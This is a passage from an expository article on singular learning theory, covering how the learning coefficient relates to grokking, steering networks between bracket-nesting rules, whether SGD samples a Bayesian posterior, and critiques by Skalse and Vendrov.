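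The analysis left out the 332 networks that didn't grok, which could have been just as informative. If a lower λ draws training towards the general solution, it would help to know whether the difference in λ was smaller for these networks or whether their training simply ended too early.

Neither study counts the weights that each solution needs. Informally, a memorising network has to store about 1,100 separate answers, while a general one needs a single method for all of them. By this reasoning, the general solution would need fewer weights, which agrees with the measured fall in λ.

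Lakkapragada mentions one case that goes against this, in which the task was to fit a sine-like curve. A wide ReLU network memorised the data, while a compact linear model built from sine and cosine waves generalised, and the memorising network had the lower estimated λ. By that estimate, the solution with more parameters was also the more degenerate one. But the case compares two different kinds of model, and Lakkapragada gives no numbers, so it is little more than an interesting lead.

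### Choosing between two bracket rules

In the previous experiments, the general and specialised solutions could differ in loss as well as λ. *Patterning* describes a cleaner comparison, based on networks that Li and colleagues had trained to classify whether strings of brackets are correctly nested (for example, (()()) is but ))(( is not).

The training set left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is wrongly nested. Two rules therefore fit all the training data, Equal-Count and Nested. Equal-Count accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Nested also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, since Equal-Count accepts ))(( and Nested rejects it.

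The researchers behind Patterning tried to change which rule the networks learned by changing the λ of each solution. They measured how strongly each training string affected λ in 30 networks, some close to each rule. Two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as (()))). Giving them more weight was supposed to raise the λ of Nested.
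- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and contain more closing than opening brackets for much of their length. Giving them more weight was supposed to raise the λ of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them to the training set doesn't make either rule more accurate than the other. The researchers then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

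| Training data | Change in estimated λ | Average accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Large rise for Nested, hardly any change for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Fall for both, larger for Nested | 49.7% |

An accuracy near zero means that the networks learned Equal-Count, and all 100 networks did so with the extra "almost nested" strings. The researchers had predicted this result from λ before they trained the new networks. The "almost equal" strings also shifted the outcome in the intended direction, although they lowered the λ of both solutions instead of raising the λ of Equal-Count as planned.

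The fall is hard to explain in theory. Under the rule for shared parameters, adding strings that a solution already fits as well as possible can raise its exact λ but never lower it. Giving more weight to strings already in the training set can't change the exact λ, because constant factors don't matter. So the estimates must reflect something that the exact λ leaves out. The extra strings may have changed the curvature of the loss, for example, or the networks may not have fitted the new strings perfectly. The method can still be useful, since curvature matters to a learner with limited data, but the experiment supports an estimate at finite resolution more than it supports λ itself.

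Another possible explanation doesn't involve λ. A string that looks nested until two extra brackets appear at the end is easy to reject by comparing totals. Many such strings might train the network to count, which would lead it to Equal-Count. To separate the two explanations, we would need strings for which they predict different outcomes.

Counting parameters gives a reasonable first guess at which rule a network will learn. Both rules need a running total, but Equal-Count checks it only at the end, while Nested checks it at every position. Equal-Count should therefore need fewer parameters, and most of the networks trained on the original data did learn it. But the extra strings don't change what either rule has to compute, so counting parameters doesn't predict the shift to 0.4% or to 49.7%.

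The same paper reports another steering experiment, which targeted the induction circuit in a language model of about three million parameters. This circuit is a general mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will come next again. When the researchers gave no weight to the text fragments most closely linked to the circuit, it hardly formed. When they gave those fragments four times the usual weight, it formed earlier and was stronger. Unlike in the bracket task, the change in weighting altered how much the circuit could reduce the training loss, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of degeneracy.

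### How close are these solutions to a general optimizer?

Ridge regression comes closest, because it takes in a new problem with every sequence and computes the weights that best fit it. But it handles only one kind of problem, with a fixed objective. It also returns a prediction rather than a plan, so it doesn't need to account for what one step will make possible later.

The other general solutions can't take a goal as input. A network that has learned addition modulo 53 computes one fixed function on 2,809 inputs, and Nested checks a string against a fixed rule. Both are general in the sense used in these experiments, which is that they work on examples the network hasn't seen.

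Their competitors aren't good models of a collection of heuristics either. The specialised regression method applies one procedure to a stored list, and Equal-Count is a single compact rule that covers every input. Memorised sums are the nearest match, but they resemble a lookup table more than a set of rules that each cover many cases.

None of these experiments measured λ in a network that plans. The taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues studied would be a natural candidate, because they have already found its map and its signal for the direction of the destination. Researchers could study longer plans in networks that play chess or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place.

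Researchers could model such a test on the bracket experiment. They could train many copies of one network on a limited set of mazes, then use held-out mazes to separate the networks that plan from those that learned lists of turns. They could then estimate λ for networks of both kinds with almost equal training loss, using the same sampler settings and several values of γ. They would also have to check that the networks sampled around a planner still plan.

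## Does training find the solution with the lower learning coefficient?

Both measures describe volume, but where gradient descent ends depends on the path it takes. In the model with the excess loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, a Bayesian learner with a million examples favors the isolated solution at the origin over the line of solutions at w₁ = 1 by a factor of about 32. The loss along the axis w₂ = 0 has a hump at w₁ = 0.8. If gradient descent starts on that axis and takes very small steps, it ends at the origin when it starts to the left of the hump and on the line when it starts to the right. More data doesn't move the hump, so it doesn't change where training ends.

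### From a distribution to a training run

Watanabe's theorem describes the posterior. To apply it to a training run, we must also assume that the run ends roughly where a random draw from the posterior would land.

This claim holds for Langevin sampling, the noisy procedure behind the λ estimates, if its steps are small and it has unlimited time, but it may need far too much time in practice. The hump in the example is 0.0067 high, so a setting at the top has e^(−0.0067n) times the posterior weight of one at the bottom. With 1,000 examples that ratio is about one in 800, and noisy training will cross fairly often. With a million examples it is less than one in 10^2900. The extra data concentrates the posterior more strongly around the point, but it also traps any run that starts on the wrong side of the hump.

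According to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), the answer depends on which limit is taken first. If training time goes to infinity before the noise goes to zero, training reaches the limit of the posterior. If the noise goes to zero first, training can stay in a local minimum forever. Scherlis and Belrose accept the strong volume hypothesis for Langevin sampling in principle, but only with unrealistically long running times. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* compares the missing step between training and the posterior to the ergodic hypothesis in physics, which lets physicists replace an average over time with an average over possible states.

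### Does ordinary training sample from the posterior?

SGD is noisy because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, SGD approximately samples from a tempered posterior if the steps and batches are small and the noise varies slowly across parameter space. A tempered posterior behaves as though the learner had seen fewer examples. Its temperature rises with the learning rate (the step size) and falls with the batch size.

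Unlike Langevin noise, batch noise can't push the weights along a completely free direction. Moving in such a direction doesn't change the loss on any example, so every batch has zero gradient along it. Langevin noise pushes equally in every direction, so it moves the weights along the free ones too. Scherlis and Belrose also note that SGD's distribution isn't Bayesian on small scales.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, account for these obstacles by modelling SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior corrected for how accessible each region is, and they report supporting experiments on several models and datasets. The correction could matter a great deal for planners, because a large region can still be hard to reach.

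One way to test the link is to count how often training reaches each solution. In the comments on a 2023 post by Joar Skalse, one commenter argued that SGD must differ greatly from posterior sampling, since networks that can learn modular addition sometimes memorise the sums instead. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior weight, so it should sometimes appear, and asked whether it appears more often than the posterior predicts. In Lakkapragada's experiment, 168 of 500 networks reached the general solution. To judge that figure, we would need to know the general solution's share of the posterior.

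### Noisier training, lower estimates

The most direct evidence for a link comes from Lau and colleagues, who trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and varied one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) were all associated with lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it couldn't explain the differences in accuracy.

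We would expect this if noise helps training leave less degenerate regions, but the tempered posterior alone doesn't predict it. A higher temperature reduces the effective number of examples, which weakens the posterior's preference for low λ when losses are equal. A higher temperature would favor the more degenerate solution only if that solution had a higher loss for its lower λ to offset.

Curvature could also explain why λ estimates fall at higher learning rates. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can't settle in a minimum with curvature above 20 in any direction, because each step overshoots by more than the last. A higher learning rate lowers this limit, which directly rules out more steep minima. The λ estimates also respond to curvature, so they could fall even if the exact λ stayed the same.

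### Changing the training method

Neither a solution's learning coefficient λ nor its number of unused parameters depends on how we found it. If two training methods reach solutions with different λ on the same network and data, we can't explain the difference with the posterior, which doesn't depend on the training method either.

Saghir and colleagues found such a difference between SGD and natural gradient descent, which rescales each step to compensate for the local curvature. If one weight has curvature 100 and another has 0.01, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 corrects the first in a single step but needs about 6,900 steps to halve the error in the second. Natural gradient descent corrects both at the same rate.

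They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Across a range of network sizes, natural gradient descent gave a higher estimated λ than SGD. It also gave a higher sum of Hessian eigenvalues. When they smoothed the rescaling, which makes the method more like SGD, the estimate fell. They also trained a network with SGD until its estimate settled, then continued training one copy with each method. The estimate often rose under natural gradient descent but stayed steady or rose more slowly under SGD. Raising SGD's learning rate made its steps much larger but didn't raise the estimate, so they attribute the effect to the direction of the steps, not their size.

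The networks are small, and both measurements respond to curvature, so the gap in exact λ could be smaller than it looks. Still, the switching experiment is good evidence that the training method affects which solution a network reaches.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) extends the point to Muon, a newer training method popular for its speed. SGD learns features one at a time, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them at the same rate. Muon therefore skips the simpler partial solutions that SGD passes through, and these sometimes contain the structure a network needs to generalise. Which method does better also depends on the data.

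This order of learning could help a general optimizer. A mechanism that acts on every input gets an average gradient 10,000 times as large as that of an equally sensitive rule that acts on one input in 10,000, so SGD should learn the shared mechanism first. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, this order would favour the optimizer, even though a Bayesian learner with 10,000 examples favoured the shallow heuristics by a factor of 10³².

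But a planner may lose this advantage if its parts are useless until they are all in place. Levine cites a theorem by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz about two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few inputs. Training in these networks proceeds in stages, and the time before each stage depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once.

### Opposing staircases

Levine proposes to study the link first in deep linear networks, where we can solve the training dynamics exactly. The correct matrix breaks up into independent parts called modes, each with a strength s. In a two-layer network that starts with suitably aligned small weights, the learned strength a of each mode follows

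τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. Growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. If τ is 1 and every mode starts at 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.0 and a mode of strength 1 at time 3.5. If the modes are far enough apart in time, the loss falls like a staircase, with a long plateau before each drop.

A Bayesian learner with a growing dataset would tend to learn the modes in the same order, since leaving out a mode of strength s adds s²/2 to the loss per example. The "opposing staircases" problem is whether some measure like λ rises as the loss falls. Lau and colleagues mention an earlier toy experiment in which the loss fell in steps while the estimated λ rose in steps, but nobody has proved that this must happen.

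Part of the difficulty is finding the right measure. Each plateau is near a saddle, a point where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The usual λ isn't defined there because the volume of settings with loss below the saddle's loss plus ε doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests one candidate, the exponent for the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

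This candidate can't increase much. The settings with exactly the saddle's loss form a boundary between regions of higher and lower loss, and this boundary has one dimension fewer than the whole space. A layer around it with thickness proportional to ε stays within the tolerance, so the exponent is at most 1 on every plateau, however many modes the network has learned. In the smallest case, two weights in sequence with loss ½(s − ab)², the exponent falls from 1 at the saddle a = b = 0 to 1/2 at the solutions where ab = s.

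We could instead measure how far the network's output moves from its current output, as Bushnaq and colleagues proposed for trained networks. For a linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, this version of the coefficient does rise, from 37.5 when the output is always zero to 50 once the network has learned all ten modes.

If a measure of this kind increases at every step, gradient descent in this network gives up degeneracy for lower loss, as a Bayesian learner does as its data grows. Training would then leave low-λ solutions one after another for as long as the loss could fall. If no sensible measure increases, the theory would lack a link to gradient descent even in one of the simplest networks. Either result would apply only to linear networks trained by gradient descent, and Muon's equal rates of learning suggest that it might not extend to other training methods.

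### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory fails to explain generalisation even for a Bayesian learner. He accepted the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent as a reasonable approximation.

One critic objects that the theory relies on the limit of unlimited data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good results, so it doesn't explain why a network with 500,000 parameters generalises from 50,000 images. He also objects that the theory leaves out the map from parameters to functions, which determines which functions are easy to represent. He thinks neural networks generalise because this map gives simple functions exponentially more parameter settings.

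To show that a low λ need not mean a simple function, Skalse used a polynomial with 15 parameters,

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

and a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1. He argued that a complicated solution such as x⁴ has a lower λ than a simpler one, because more parameter changes leave it the same.

The example doesn't work as intended. With one training point, the loss depends only on f(1), which θ₁ can always change, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. If the inputs vary, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 whether or not its correct value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both the constant 1 and x⁴. At their most degenerate settings, the constant has multiplicity 11 and x⁴ has multiplicity 7, which slightly favours the constant.

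The general point still holds, because a different model, f(x) = v + (1 + u³)x² with varied inputs, does what he wanted. If the correct function is x², the solution is at u = 0, where the cube flattens the loss, and λ is 2/3, compared with 1 if the correct function is the constant 1.

In the replies, Murfet agreed that such models can exist, since λ measures how easily a model can refine an almost correct setting rather than how simple the function is. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ does depend on the map, together with the true distribution and the prior. He is right, but this only partly answers Skalse, because the theorem holds for good and bad maps alike. Someone still has to show that λ is low for the functions we care about.

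Murfet wrote that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, subject to open questions about finite data and SGD. He said it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, though it reduces that question to why their loss, their λ and one related quantity are low. He also conceded that some introductions to the theory had led readers to expect more.

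Skalse accepted that this reduction is useful and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. He also expected the theory to help explain sudden changes during training, but he thought studying the map directly was more promising. Murfet saw a bigger gap between Bayesian learning and SGD than Skalse did, even though Skalse was the critic.

They left the question of finite data to experiment. Murfet said that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in a toy model with fairly little data, but that nobody knew whether it would for large language models. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a later post, warns that errors in the formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters when data is finite. In a network with 10,000 weights, for example, an error of one nat per weight would change the posterior odds by a factor of e^10,000.

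### Weight decay as a rival explanation

Vendrov argued that large networks generalise because of weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This penalty can rank solutions differently from both the parameter count and the learning coefficient λ. If the optimizer needs 24 weights of size 1 and the heuristics need 40 of size 0.5, their sums of squares are 24 and 10, so weight decay favours the heuristics. But the optimizer needs fewer parameters and, if the loss is quadratic, has a lower λ.

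Weight decay can also favour using more weights than necessary. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², we could set one weight to 1 and delete the other. But the weight decay penalty is smallest when both weights are 0.5, which halves the sum of squares. All the solutions have the same learning coefficient, λ = 1/2.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats weight decay as a Gaussian prior over the weights, and the effect of a fixed prior fades as data accumulates. But practitioners often keep the strength of weight decay fixed when they add data, and the penalty then acts like a difference in loss per example. In the case above, a strength of 0.0001 favors the heuristics by 0.0014 nats per example. This outweighs the optimizer's advantage of 8 in λ after about 63,000 examples. By a million examples, weight decay favors the heuristics by 1,400 nats, while the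 lower λ favors the optimizer by only 110.

The two explanations can also make the same prediction. Weight decay pushes a spare unit's incoming and outgoing weights to zero, where the solution is at least as degenerate as its neighbours. Lau and colleagues found that stronger weight decay was associated with lower estimated λ in ResNet18, which fits either explanation. A better test would be to train on a task in which the solution with smaller weights has the higher λ, vary the strength of weight decay, and count how often training reaches each solution.
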